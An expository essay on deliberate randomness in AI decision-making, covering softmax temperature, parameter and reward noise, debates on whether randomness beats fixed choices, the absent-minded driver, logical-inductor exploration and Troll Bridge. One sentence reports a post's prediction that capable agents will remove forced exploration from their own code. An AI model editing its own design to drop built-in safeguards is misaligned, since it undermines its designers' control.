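# Deliberate randomness in an AI system's decisions and its effect on goal-directed behaviour

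## Where randomness can enter an AI system's decisions

Designers deliberately add randomness to many AI systems. A program learning a game makes some random moves to find out what they lead to. A language model usually picks its next word at random, with likelier words having a higher chance, instead of always taking the most likely one. Some training methods add random numbers to a system's internal settings or to the scores it learns from. Some proposals use random choice as a safety measure, because a system that always takes the highest-scoring option may choose one that scores well for bad reasons.

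People often worry that randomness will make an AI system erratic, which could mean either that its actions become less reliable or that it comes to pursue a different goal. An experiment can determine whether the actions became less reliable without determining whether the goal changed.

The idea of deliberately adding randomness is about as old as the idea of a learning machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) judged it "probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine". His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51, or guess at random until a guess works. Guessing requires no record of past attempts but may repeat some of them, while counting up may start with a long stretch that holds no solutions. Turing saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher.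 He thought very many behaviours would do so, and concluded that the random method was probably better.

Turing's example gives weak support to his argument for random search. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 fits, so counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random guessing with repeats takes about 149 tries on average. Randomness looks better when there are many solutions, as Turing assumed there are in learning. The Turing scholar Copeland notes that the random element appears in more than one of Turing's discussions of machine intelligence. But Turing wanted only a little randomness, and described intelligent behaviour as a slight departure from the complete discipline of computation, too slight to produce random behaviour or pointless loops.

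### A robot with three routes

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. A delivery robot is a common example. *1.6 Prototypical Applications*, part of an online AI textbook at artint.info, describes one that carries packages, mail and coffee around an office. Suppose such a robot can get from the mail room to the far wing by the main corridor, the courtyard or the basement.

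The robot's objective is what its designers built or trained it to achieve, here prompt delivery. Its reward is a number that measures progress towards the objective and is higher the sooner a parcel arrives. Its policy is the rule that turns its situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses the standard mathematical framework for this, the Markov decision process, which consists of sets of situations (states) and actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states each action can lead to.

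Say the robot has estimated how well each route pays and holds the scores 2 for the corridor, 1 for the courtyard and 0 for the basement. A policy without noise takes the corridor every time. The usual way to add noise is the softmax rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(score/T):

P(route) = exp(score of route / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over all routes

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the corridor gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. The table gives the other cases, with the entropy of each policy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, from zero bits when one action is certain to 1.58 bits when three are equally likely. (The percentages are rounded, so a row need not add up to 100.)

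| Temperature | Corridor (score 2) | Courtyard (score 1) | Basement (score 0) | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.47 bits |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best-scoring action approaches 1. At very high temperatures, all the options are almost equally likely. artint.info's *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example at T = 1, where the rule picks an option that scores two points lower than another about 14% as often. This matches the ratio of the basement to the corridor in the middle row.

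Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1000 to every score changes no probability (teaching slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms*, 2023). Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature T. A temperature therefore means little unless the scale of the scores is known. It also follows that softmax randomises mostly between options with similar scores. It rarely picks an option that scores far below the best one unless the temperature is high.

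### Four places to put the noise

Softmax adds randomness when the system chooses an action, the last step before the robot moves, and leaves the actions' scores unchanged. When the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, engineers instead add a small random number to the policy's output. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* that if the same state recurs within a run, an agent with this kind of noise will almost certainly act differently the second time. A robot that passes the same junction twice may swing wide the first time and cut the corner the second, even though nothing about the junction has changed.

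Designers can also add noise to a system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (in a neural network, its weights). Plappert and colleagues add to each parameter a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, then keep the altered network fixed for a whole episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. This changes the robot's behaviour slightly but keeps it consistent within the episode, so a robot that cuts the corner at a junction will do so every time it reaches that junction during the attempt.

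It is hard to choose how much parameter noise to add, because a given change to the weights may alter the actions a lot or hardly at all, and this sensitivity shifts during training. Plappert and colleagues therefore measured how far the noisy policy's actions were from the clean policy's, and adjusted the noise to keep that distance near a target. This also let them compare parameter noise with action noise at similar strength. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, agents with action noise or no noise soon settled into flipping onto their backs and wriggling forward. Agents with parameter noise began the same way but later abandoned this behaviour. On two other simulated bodies, parameter noise did about as well as the alternatives. Where noise enters can therefore matter even at similar strength, but on many tasks it makes little difference.

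Researchers have recently applied parameter noise to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a way of training language models in which an automatic checker, such as an answer key, supplies the reward. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) perturb a model's weights before it writes a solution and hold them fixed until it finishes, so that the whole chain of reasoning follows one altered policy. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also adjusts the noise itself during training. It notes that noise in the weights can completely alter the probabilities of the next token (the word or word-piece a model produces at each step). Similar noise can arise by accident. Bai and colleagues cite work in which quantisation, the storing of weights at lower precision to save computation, improved exploration as a side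 effect.

Randomness can enter at a third point, the belief on which the agent acts. Suppose the robot thinks it 70% likely that the courtyard door is open. With Thompson sampling, it draws one answer from that belief each morning, "open" on 70% of mornings, and plans the whole trip as if the answer were true. Arumugam and Griffiths built a version out of three language models and tested it on tasks including the word-guessing game Wordle. One model proposes a hidden word consistent with what the agent knows, another plays as though that word were the answer, and the third revises the written summary of what remains uncertain. When the belief is accurate, the randomness fades as the agent learns, because every draw gives the same answer once the evidence has settled the matter. A softmax policy at a fixed temperature keeps choosing at random however much the agent has learned.

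Finally, designers can add noise to the reward. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a random number with an average of zero to each reward and shrink this noise as training proceeds. For example, the robot might record a delivery worth 2 as 2.4 one day and 1.7 the next. The noise doesn't change that day's trip, because it can affect behaviour only through what the robot learns from the record.

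The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also counts noise in the agent's observations as a source of randomness. This noise leaves the policy unchanged but gives it slightly inaccurate information about the situation.

### Seeds, dice and slippery floors

Most "random" numbers in computing are pseudorandom, meaning that a fixed calculation produces them from a starting value called the seed. The mathematics blog bit-player credits John von Neumann with the first such method for a digital computer. His method squares the seed, takes the middle digits as the next number, and repeats. Squaring 1234 gives 01522756, so the next number is 5227, followed by 3215 and 3362. The method was poor because the sequence soon falls into a loop, but like any pseudorandom method, it always gives the same sequence from the same seed.

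Physical randomness, from electronic noise or a die, has no seed and nobody can replay it. Turing described a computer with instructions to throw a die, and noted that an observer may not be able to tell it from a machine that takes its choices from the digits of pi. The source of randomness rarely matters for the robot's daily behaviour, but it matters a good deal to its engineers, who can rerun a strange decision exactly if they have a recorded seed and everything else is unchanged. It also matters when an adversary might learn the seed and predict the choices.

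Added noise, which designers can reduce, also differs from randomness in the environment, which the policy has to cope with. In a grid world described in artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes*, a robot that tries to move one way succeeds with probability 0.7 and goes each of the other three ways with probability 0.1. Even if its policy has no randomness, the robot can take a different path on every run, so scattered paths alone do not show that the policy is noisy. Putting the system in the same state many times and recording which action it selects, rather than where it ends up, tests for noise in the policy itself.

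### Fixed systems and learning systems

In a fixed system, noise changes actions but not parameters. If the robot's scores are frozen at 2, 1 and 0 and it runs at T = 1, it takes the basement on about 9% of days, both this year and next. If the temperature is then lowered close to zero, it takes the corridor every day, regardless of its earlier random choices. A random action can still have lasting effects in the world, such as leaving the robot in the basement, but it doesn't change the rule for choosing.

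The robot can also learn, by moving the score of the route it took halfway towards the reward it received. One day a random draw sends it through the basement, and the trip earns a reward of 3. The basement's score rises from 0 to 1.5, and its probability at T = 1 rises from 9% to 31%. A second such trip lifts the score to 2.25, above the corridor's 2. If the engineers then remove all the noise, the robot takes the basement every day. An identical robot with a different seed, which never tried the basement, still takes the corridor, because the effects of the earlier random draws remain in each robot's parameters.

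That may be a useful discovery or bad luck. If the basement is actually slow and the robot goes on learning, it will keep using the route and the route's score will come back down. Estimates that are too low are harder to correct. According to artint.info, a good action can get a low estimate by chance and never recover, because an agent with no further source of exploration stops trying it.

Ma and colleagues write out the same effect for a neural network. They compare one training step on clean targets with one on targets that carry noise ε:

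noisy parameters = clean parameters + (α/B) × sum of Jᵢᵀεᵢ

Here α is the size of the learning step, B is the number of examples in the batch, and Jᵢ measures how the network's output on example i responds to each parameter. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the average output over many hypothetical runs, but it displaces the output of any single run and increases the spread across runs. According to the paper, this extra spread accumulates over successive steps. The proof covers a single step from a common starting point, using a linear approximation of the network. It does not cover a full training run, in which the displaced policy would collect different experience.

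Parameter noise alters a network's parameters by design. In one of their set-ups, Plappert and colleagues apply the noise only to the copy of the network that chooses actions, then train the clean network on the experience that copy collected. Bai and colleagues do much the same, but correct for the fact that a different policy produced the data. Both discard the random numbers, which affect the clean network only through what it learns from the experience they led to.

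Turing discussed a version of this as a paradox, asking how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only more limited, temporary rules. In the robot, these are the scores, while the instruction to move a score halfway towards the reward never changes.

### What "destabilise" could mean

In the mildest sense, randomness means that a system's actions vary. At T = 2, the robot is hard to predict on any given morning and takes its best route only half the time. One can measure this variation directly, by computing entropy or by rerunning the system with different seeds. It makes the robot perform worse, but the losses need not grow. Over a year of deliveries, the fixed robot's overall results at T = 2 are predictable because the variation averages out.

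A deviation is worse when the system cannot recover from it. A robot that takes one wrong turn may replan and lose a minute, or it may reach a place its policy handles badly, make a second mistake there, and get further off course with every step. Even a low-entropy policy that is nearly always right in familiar places can be unable to recover from one rare slip. To test for this, engineers have to push the system off course and watch what it does next. Turing contrasted the physical universe, where moving one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, with digital machines, which do not amplify tiny errors in this way. That property does not limit the effects of deliberate noise, because a randomly chosen action is a full step to a different state, not a tiny error.

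The third possibility is a changed objective, where the system comes to steer towards something else. The robot that switched to the basement after two lucky trips has a new policy, but its designers still want prompt delivery and its reward still measures that. Its objective would have changed if noise had led it to seek out long drives for their own sake. Such a robot might choose the long way round every morning, with zero entropy, while the scattered robot at T = 2 may have kept its objective, so counting erratic actions cannot show whether an objective has changed. A better test is to train one system with noise and another without, run both without noise, and compare what each works towards in situations where prompt delivery and long drives call for different routes.

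## When a random choice can beat the best fixed choice

Suppose the delivery robot's scores are accurate, so the corridor is worth 2, the courtyard 1 and the basement 0. At a temperature of 1, the robot takes these routes on about 67%, 24% and 9% of days, and averages about 1.6 a day. A robot that takes the corridor every day gets 2. Choosing randomly can't beat that at any temperature, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

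The same reasoning covers any choice under uncertainty. An option's expected utility (EU) is the value of each outcome it might have, weighted by that outcome's probability. If a policy picks option i with probability rᵢ, then

EU of the policy = r₁ × EU₁ + r₂ × EU₂ + … + rₙ × EUₙ

This sum cannot exceed the largest EU in it, so some fixed choice always does at least as well as the mixture. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, applies the argument to a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction, suspects that a patrol officer might be watching, and considers tossing a coin to decide whether to stop. Once the driver has assigned a probability to the officer being there and utilities to being fined and to stopping, either stopping or driving on is at least as good as tossing the coin.

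The argument is valid, but it assumes that the agent has probabilities for the situations it might be in, that the world does not react to how the agent chooses, and that the agent can carry out the fixed choice the argument recommends. Most disputes about the value of randomness are about whether one of these assumptions holds.

### Yudkowsky's case against noise

In *Worse Than Random* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that noise can improve an algorithm only if some step of the algorithm does worse than random. He added that anyone who knows which step that is can usually use that knowledge to write a better algorithm without noise.

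Yudkowsky's main example is a push-button lock with 20 numbers and four positions, which allows 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. Entering random combinations is an obvious improvement. Yudkowsky traced the improvement to the known fact that the lock's combination stays the same, so a combination that has failed once will fail again. A program that makes full use of this fact tries the combinations in order and never repeats one.

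The arithmetic supports him. Going through the combinations in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Random entry takes 160,000 on average, and about 37% of the time it has not found the combination after 160,000 tries. If the lock picked a new combination every second, all three programs would do equally well, because a failed try would reveal nothing about the next combination.

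Yudkowsky explained the benefits of noise in training in the same way. A network trained on 70 blue cards and 30 red ones might predict blue with 90% confidence because each example moves its parameters too far. Its programmer could then mix random cards into the data until the prediction falls to 70%. This cancels one error with another, and if the original cards came in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the network may now miss the pattern. Smaller learning steps would have fixed the problem and kept the data clean.

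He allowed exceptions for opponents who try to predict the system, and for cases where using all the available knowledge takes more resources than the improvement justifies. The second exception covers many cases, since engineers often add noise because they don't understand a system well enough to correct it directly. So his rule doesn't justify removing the noise from a system that works. He was making a claim about where the improvement comes from, which implies that a better-informed designer could do without the noise.

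### The weighted majority algorithm

The day after that essay, Yudkowsky discussed a harder case, in which a proof seems to show that randomness helps. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) describes Littlestone and Warmuth's method for combining the answers of n "experts" to a series of yes-or-no questions. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm gives the answer with more total weight. After the correct answer is revealed, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. The proof makes no assumption about how good the experts are or where the questions come from.

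Let M be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes and m the number the best expert makes. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. That part is halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. The total starts at n, so after M mistakes it is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. It is also at least (1/2)ᵐ, which is what remains of the best expert's weight. Therefore

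(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

The randomised version picks each answer with probability equal to its share of the weight. If a share Fᵢ of the weight is wrong in round i, the algorithm errs with probability Fᵢ, so its expected number of mistakes is the sum of the Fᵢ. The total weight is multiplied by (1 − Fᵢ/2) in that round, whatever the algorithm answered. Hence

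(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × product of (1 − Fᵢ/2)

Taking natural logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is at least x, gives

expected M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n

With 16 experts, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the first bound is 2.41 × (10 + 4), or about 34. The second is 13.9 + 5.5, or about 19. Random answers seem to remove over 40% of the possible mistakes, even though they often go against the majority of the weight.

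The gain comes from the fixed version's worst case, when slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer. The fixed version is then certain to make a mistake, and the total weight falls by only a quarter, while the randomised version has nearly an even chance of being right. Exploration plays no part in the gain, because the algorithm receives the true answer every round whatever it predicted, and the weights change in the same way in both versions.

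Yudkowsky pointed out that only an adversary would produce such rounds one after another, choosing each question to fit the current weights. The proof assumes that this adversary can predict everything the fixed version does but can't see the randomised version's draws. If the adversary gets a copy of the random bits, the better bound no longer holds, and the randomised version can do worse than the fixed one. For example, when the randomised version draws an answer with only 10% of the weight behind it, the adversary can make that answer wrong, and the total weight falls by only 5%.

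He also noted that a lower upper bound doesn't prove better performance, since both versions might make eight mistakes in practice. He predicted that the fixed version would do better on ordinary problems where some experts beat chance. For example, if the answer with 70% of the weight is right 70% of the time, the fixed version is right 70% of the time, while the randomised version is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A commenter who simulated independent experts found that the randomised version did worse on average, and that both made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allow. This informal check supports the prediction, but it covered only one kind of data.

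### Aaronson's and Steinhardt's replies

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He fully accepted the averaging argument that randomness never helps for any given probability distribution over inputs. But he wanted a guarantee that holds for every input, and he said randomness provably can help with that.

Aaronson's first example compared a fixed program that is always right with a sampling program that is right with high probability. Another commenter objected that these are different goals, and he replaced it with an example where both programs are always right. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains exactly 250 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and a program must determine which half. Finding a single one is enough. For any fixed order of inspection, some string requires the program to inspect at least 251 bits.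 A program that inspects bits at random has a 1/4 chance of finding a one each time, so it needs four inspections on average for every string.

Critics replied that a fixed program that alternates between the halves would also finish within a few looks on most strings. It does badly only on strings whose ones happen to come late in its search order. Yudkowsky suggested dropping "worst case" and saying openly that the environment is a superintelligent adversary who can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that theorists assume something like this, but said they do so because they don't presume to know what inputs will turn up. Yudkowsky answered that once you know your distribution, you should work with it, which Aaronson called "an enormous 'once'".

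The random program's average is over its own draws, so its guarantee holds for each string. The fixed program's average is over strings, so its guarantee is only as good as the designer's assumption about which strings will occur. Yudkowsky is right that good information about the inputs makes random choice unnecessary, but as Aaronson points out, designers often lack that information, and inventing a distribution can be worse than having none.

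Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, sided with Aaronson and argued that the need for randomness is much more common than talk of superintelligence suggests. In rock-paper-scissors, a player needs randomness even against someone only slightly better at guessing. Playing each move a third of the time guarantees that nobody can beat the player on average. However, against someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, while random play only breaks even. Randomising helps when the opponent is likely to notice a pattern and respond, that is, when the world reacts to how the agent chooses.

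A random choice can beat the best fixed choice even without an opponent. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a seller values an item at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can agree that the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of receiving it. Each then gains $50 on average from a trade that could not otherwise take place. The lottery here is a new option rather than a mixture of deals they could already make.

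Steinhardt also defended randomised trials. To find out whether a training programme raises earnings, researchers can assign people to it at random, so that no unnoticed trait decides who takes part. Icard reports the standard objection that researchers should deliberately balance any trait they know to matter. If two of four participants have such a trait, a purely random split into two pairs will put those two together a third of the time, leaving the groups badly unbalanced. The objection works for known traits, but deliberate balancing gives little help with traits nobody has thought of, which are Steinhardt's main concern.

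Steinhardt made a similar point about software. Programmers reuse components in many settings, and a component that works only for a certain distribution of inputs imposes that requirement on every program that calls it. A component guaranteed to work for all inputs avoids this problem. He also drew on an open question in complexity theory, whether P equals BPP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that ordinary programs can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. BPP contains those that randomised programs can solve in such a time with a tiny chance of error on every input. Steinhardt argued that if randomness were obviously useless, the two classes would obviously be the same, yet nobody has proved that they are.

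That argument doesn't settle much, because most researchers believe the classes are the same, as both Steinhardt and Icard acknowledge. If they are, randomness never makes an infeasible problem of this kind feasible, although it might still save a lot of time. The likely route to a proof doesn't fully support either side, because it relies on pseudorandom generators good enough to replace true randomness rather than on careful reasoning about the inputs. A program might then work without true randomness, but it would still make choices that look random.

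### A driver who cannot remember

Randomness can help even an agent that knows all the probabilities and has no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man planning his drive home from a bar. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

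A fixed plan has to prescribe the same action at both exits. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1, so the best fixed plan takes him to the motel. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p, making a fresh random choice at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

expected payoff = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. The driver then ends up in the disastrous area on a third of nights, at home on two ninths and at the motel on four ninths. He is far less predictable than a driver who always sleeps at the motel, but does better on average under the same payoffs.

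Randomising helps him only if he does it separately at each exit. He can then continue once and leave at the next exit, which no fixed plan available to him can do. If he instead tosses one coin in the bar and follows the result all night, he either exits at the first opportunity or never exits, so the averaging argument applies and he averages at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising during the journey can beat every fixed plan only in problems of this kind, where the agent may face the same decision twice and cannot tell the occasions apart.

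They were chiefly interested in a puzzle that follows from the best random plan. A driver using that plan reaches the second exit twice for every three times he reaches the first, so on reaching an exit he might put the probability that it is the first at 0.6. To maximise his expected payoff from there, he would continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. But a driver who always did this would average only 1. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that a careful analysis shows no inconsistency between planning and acting. Wei Dai (2009), in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, recommends working out the best plan at the start and following it at every exit. That advice is easy to follow for a programmed system, because the designer can build in the value 2/3.

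A commenter on Wei Dai's post took the example as a refutation of Yudkowsky. It does refute the claim that some fixed policy with the same abilities always does at least as well, but not the more modest claim that extra resources make noise unnecessary, since one bit of memory would let the driver get home every night for a payoff of 4. A commenter on a 2012 rerun of *Worse Than Random* tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that a forgetful agent's past and future selves count as other players. Yudkowsky's exception for opponents would then have to include players who want exactly the same thing.

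Icard argues that cases like this are common because every real agent has limited memory. Consider an agent that watches a coin and must keep guessing whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, when both are equally likely at the start. The agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best fixed rule starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently at the first tail. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and barely more than half the time after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has nearly always produced a tail. An agent can do better if, after switching, it returns to its first guess with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees a head. These random returns partly make up for its inability to remember how many tails have come up, and it is right about 77% of the time, however long it watches.

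Icard's version of the stop-sign problem has smaller stakes. A driver will meet 35 signs, with a 10% chance of an officer at each and a fine of 20, and every extra stop adds more wear to the car than the last. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver with no memory can't follow this plan because they can't count stops. For them, always stopping costs 28.1, while driving through at random 10% of the time costs 27.4. Randomness therefore recovers most of the loss from having no memory, but the savings are small, and an engineer who could add a counter would do better to add one.

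### Exploration as a repair for untaken actions

Decision theorists have also used randomness to give an agent evidence about actions it would otherwise never take. Much of this work uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, including statements about what the agent's own program will do. The probabilities work like market prices. Simple programs called traders bet on statements, and gain or lose wealth as those statements are proved or disproved.

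An agent of this kind estimates how much utility it will get if it takes each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for an action is a ratio:

EU given the action = (expected utility, counting only cases where the agent takes the action) ÷ (probability of the action)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined. Any belief about the action's results is then consistent with the evidence.

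*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can go wrong in a very easy problem. An agent chooses between 5 and 10 and receives the amount it chose. One wealthy trader bets that taking 5 would yield 5 and that taking 10 would yield something worse. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because the bet about 5 is correct and the bet about 10 is void when the agent doesn't take 10. It can do the same in every later round, so the agent keeps taking 5 forever. Commenters pointed out that a version of the inductor that gives more weight to proofs would solve this problem, but the difficulty remains for agents that have to learn the effects of their actions from experience.

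The usual fix is to make the agent take every action with at least some small probability ε. It then sometimes takes 10 and receives 10, so the trader loses money on the bet, which corrects the estimates. Garrabrant notes that the agent eventually chooses 10 in all but a small share of rounds, which depends on ε. The fix is less precise when ε is very small, because dividing by a small probability magnifies errors, by a factor of 100 when the probability is 1%. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) cites a theorem to this effect.

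The agent can now take an action for two reasons, because it looks best or because a random draw called for it, and other parties may respond differently to the two. Garrabrant changes the payoffs so that the agent still gets the amount it takes, but also gets a much larger bonus if a predictor expects it to take 5. The predictor has only the agent's information, so it can't foresee the random draws. If the bonus is 100, an agent that nearly always takes 5 gets 105 when it does so and 110 in the rare rounds when it explores by taking 10. It concludes that 10 is better and switches. The predictor then learns to expect 10, and the agent gets 10 a round instead of 105. The agent correctly measured the payoff from taking 10 unexpectedly, but wrongly assumed it would get the same payoff from taking 10 regularly.

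The same mistake spoils cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent's opponent is about equally powerful and tries to copy whatever it expects the agent to do. If the two start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect the agent's random defections, so it keeps cooperating and the agent gains from them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up worse off. In these examples, the agent's utility function never changes, but exploration misleads the agent about how to maximise it.

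### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment penalises exploration itself. An agent can stay on its side of a river for a payoff of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. If the agent crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.

If the agent starts out believing that crossing is worth less than 0.5, it crosses only when exploring. It gets 0 every time, which adds to its evidence that crossing is bad. Exploration was meant to correct false beliefs like this one, but here it reinforces the belief. An agent that starts out optimistic crosses on purpose, gets 1, and keeps crossing.

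*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair, because one can design a similar troll against almost any method of exploring. The troll could punish agents that try an action because they deliberately overrate it, or because they value the information. The post exempted Thompson sampling, where the agent acts on a randomly drawn belief, but after a comment its author accepted that a troll could target that too. Learning what causes what depends heavily on experiments, and this environment makes experiments misleading, so it would be unreasonable to expect any learner to do well there.

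In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski agrees that a troll who punishes exploration is merely unfair to learning agents, and notes that it traps only those that start out pessimistic. He finds the original version of the problem much more worrying, because the agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start, when it could have crossed safely. In that version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's system of logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and in that case the bridge really would explode. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore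 does prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it refuses to cross.

### Exploring less, or more predictably

*Musings on Exploration* argues that irreversible actions are a better objection to forced exploration than trolls are. For example, an aircraft near the ground should not fly downwards just to explore. An agent with a 0.1% chance of trying a given fatal action at each decision has a 63% chance of trying it within 1,000 decisions, and is certain to try it given unlimited time. The post also predicts that capable agents will remove forced exploration from their own code.

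One response is density-zero exploration, where the agent explores ever more rarely but never stops. For example, it might explore with probability 1/t at decision t. By the millionth decision the chance is one in a million, so exploration does almost no harm per decision. Yet the expected number of exploratory steps keeps growing, from about 7.5 in the first thousand decisions to about 14 in the first million, and has no upper limit. A trader that bets against a good action at every decision must therefore lose without limit.

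The trader can get around this schedule by placing false bets only at decisions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the probabilities of exploration add up to just 1. If those decisions matter most, the agent may get them wrong indefinitely. A more elaborate schedule prevents this by giving a share of exploration to every subset of decisions that an efficient program could pick out. Within each subset, the agent explores at the k-th decision with probability proportional to 1/k. Each subset then gets unlimited exploration in total, while the overall rate still falls towards zero.

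Density-zero exploration solves the problem of loss per decision when actions have only short-term effects. It does not prevent fatal actions, because an agent that never stops exploring eventually tries them. It also does not help against predictors or imitators, because they still do not anticipate the exploratory steps.

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) addresses the surprise by letting others foresee exploratory actions, so that the agent learns what happens when it takes those actions reliably. But if the agent can foresee them too, it is again certain which actions it won't take, and the ratio is undefined again. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also exploit predictable cooperation. The post therefore proposes that the agent explore whole policies, drawing one at random at an early stage of its own reasoning, when it cannot yet predict the draw but others who have computed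 for longer can. One candidate policy is to cooperate slightly more often than the agent expects its opponent to, which gives an opponent who can see the policy a reason to cooperate. According to the post, a clever opponent could still defect and hold out for a more generous policy, and nobody has a good definition of how early the choice should be.

Demski would drop forced exploration. He wants agents to try an apparently inferior action only when they expect the value of the information to outweigh the loss, so they can avoid actions they consider too dangerous. For Troll Bridge, he suggests keeping two sets of estimates: what the agent expects if it learns that it will cross, and what it expects crossing to bring about. The two should match in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. They could differ inside a hypothetical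 chain of reasoning, which would block the proof that crossing is disastrous. Demski had not worked out a detailed theory when he wrote this. He expected that any guarantee of successful learning would have to assume that the environment has no irreversible traps, or at least that the agent believes it has none.

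## Random actions as a way of learning

An agent that doesn't yet know how much reward its actions bring has to divide its time between the action that looks best so far and others that might turn out better. In the simplest version of this problem, the two-armed bandit, the agent chooses between two slot machines, or arms. Suppose one arm pays out on 60% of pulls and the other on 50%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Nobody is trying to predict the agent, and no pull affects the outcome of a later one. Researchers measure the agent's losses while learning by regret, the number of payouts it can expect to miss compared with pulling the better arm every time. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret.

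Without exploration, an agent can get stuck on the worse arm. For example, an agent might try each arm once and then always pull the one with the higher success rate so far. On 20% of runs, the better arm fails on its first try (probability 0.4) and the worse arm succeeds (probability 0.5). The agent then never returns to the better arm, because that arm's recorded success rate stays at 0% while the worse arm's stays above 0%. On those runs, it gets on average 100 fewer successes per 1,000 pulls than it would from the better arm, so the average loss over all runs is at least 20 successes per 1,000 pulls.

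### Four ways to choose an arm

An epsilon-greedy agent choosing between two arms picks one at random with probability ε, and otherwise pulls the one with the better record. It can't get stuck on the worse arm, because it keeps collecting evidence about both. But the random pulls continue after the agent has learned which arm is better. With ε fixed at 0.1, one pull in ten is random, and half of those land on the worse arm. If that arm succeeds 10 percentage points less often, the agent loses about 5 successes in every 1,000 pulls, or 5,000 in a million.

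Designers therefore reduce ε over time, but they can reduce it too fast. Telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence takes about 200 pulls of each arm, but exploring with probability 1/t at pull t gives only about 14 random pulls in the first million. If the agent instead explores on each of the first 400 pulls and with probability 400/t after that, it makes about 3,500 random pulls in a million and loses about 180 successes. Choosing the number 400, however, required knowing the gap between the arms. If the rates were 0.60 and 0.59, the agent would need about a hundred times as many pulls to tell them apart.

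Softmax exploration applies the softmax rule to the arms' estimated success rates, and it works poorly when those rates are close. At a temperature of 1, it gives the worse arm 47% of the pulls. Reducing that share to 5%, as in epsilon-greedy, requires a temperature of about 0.034. At that temperature, if early bad luck had left the better arm with an estimate of 0, the agent would try it about once in 2.5 million pulls.

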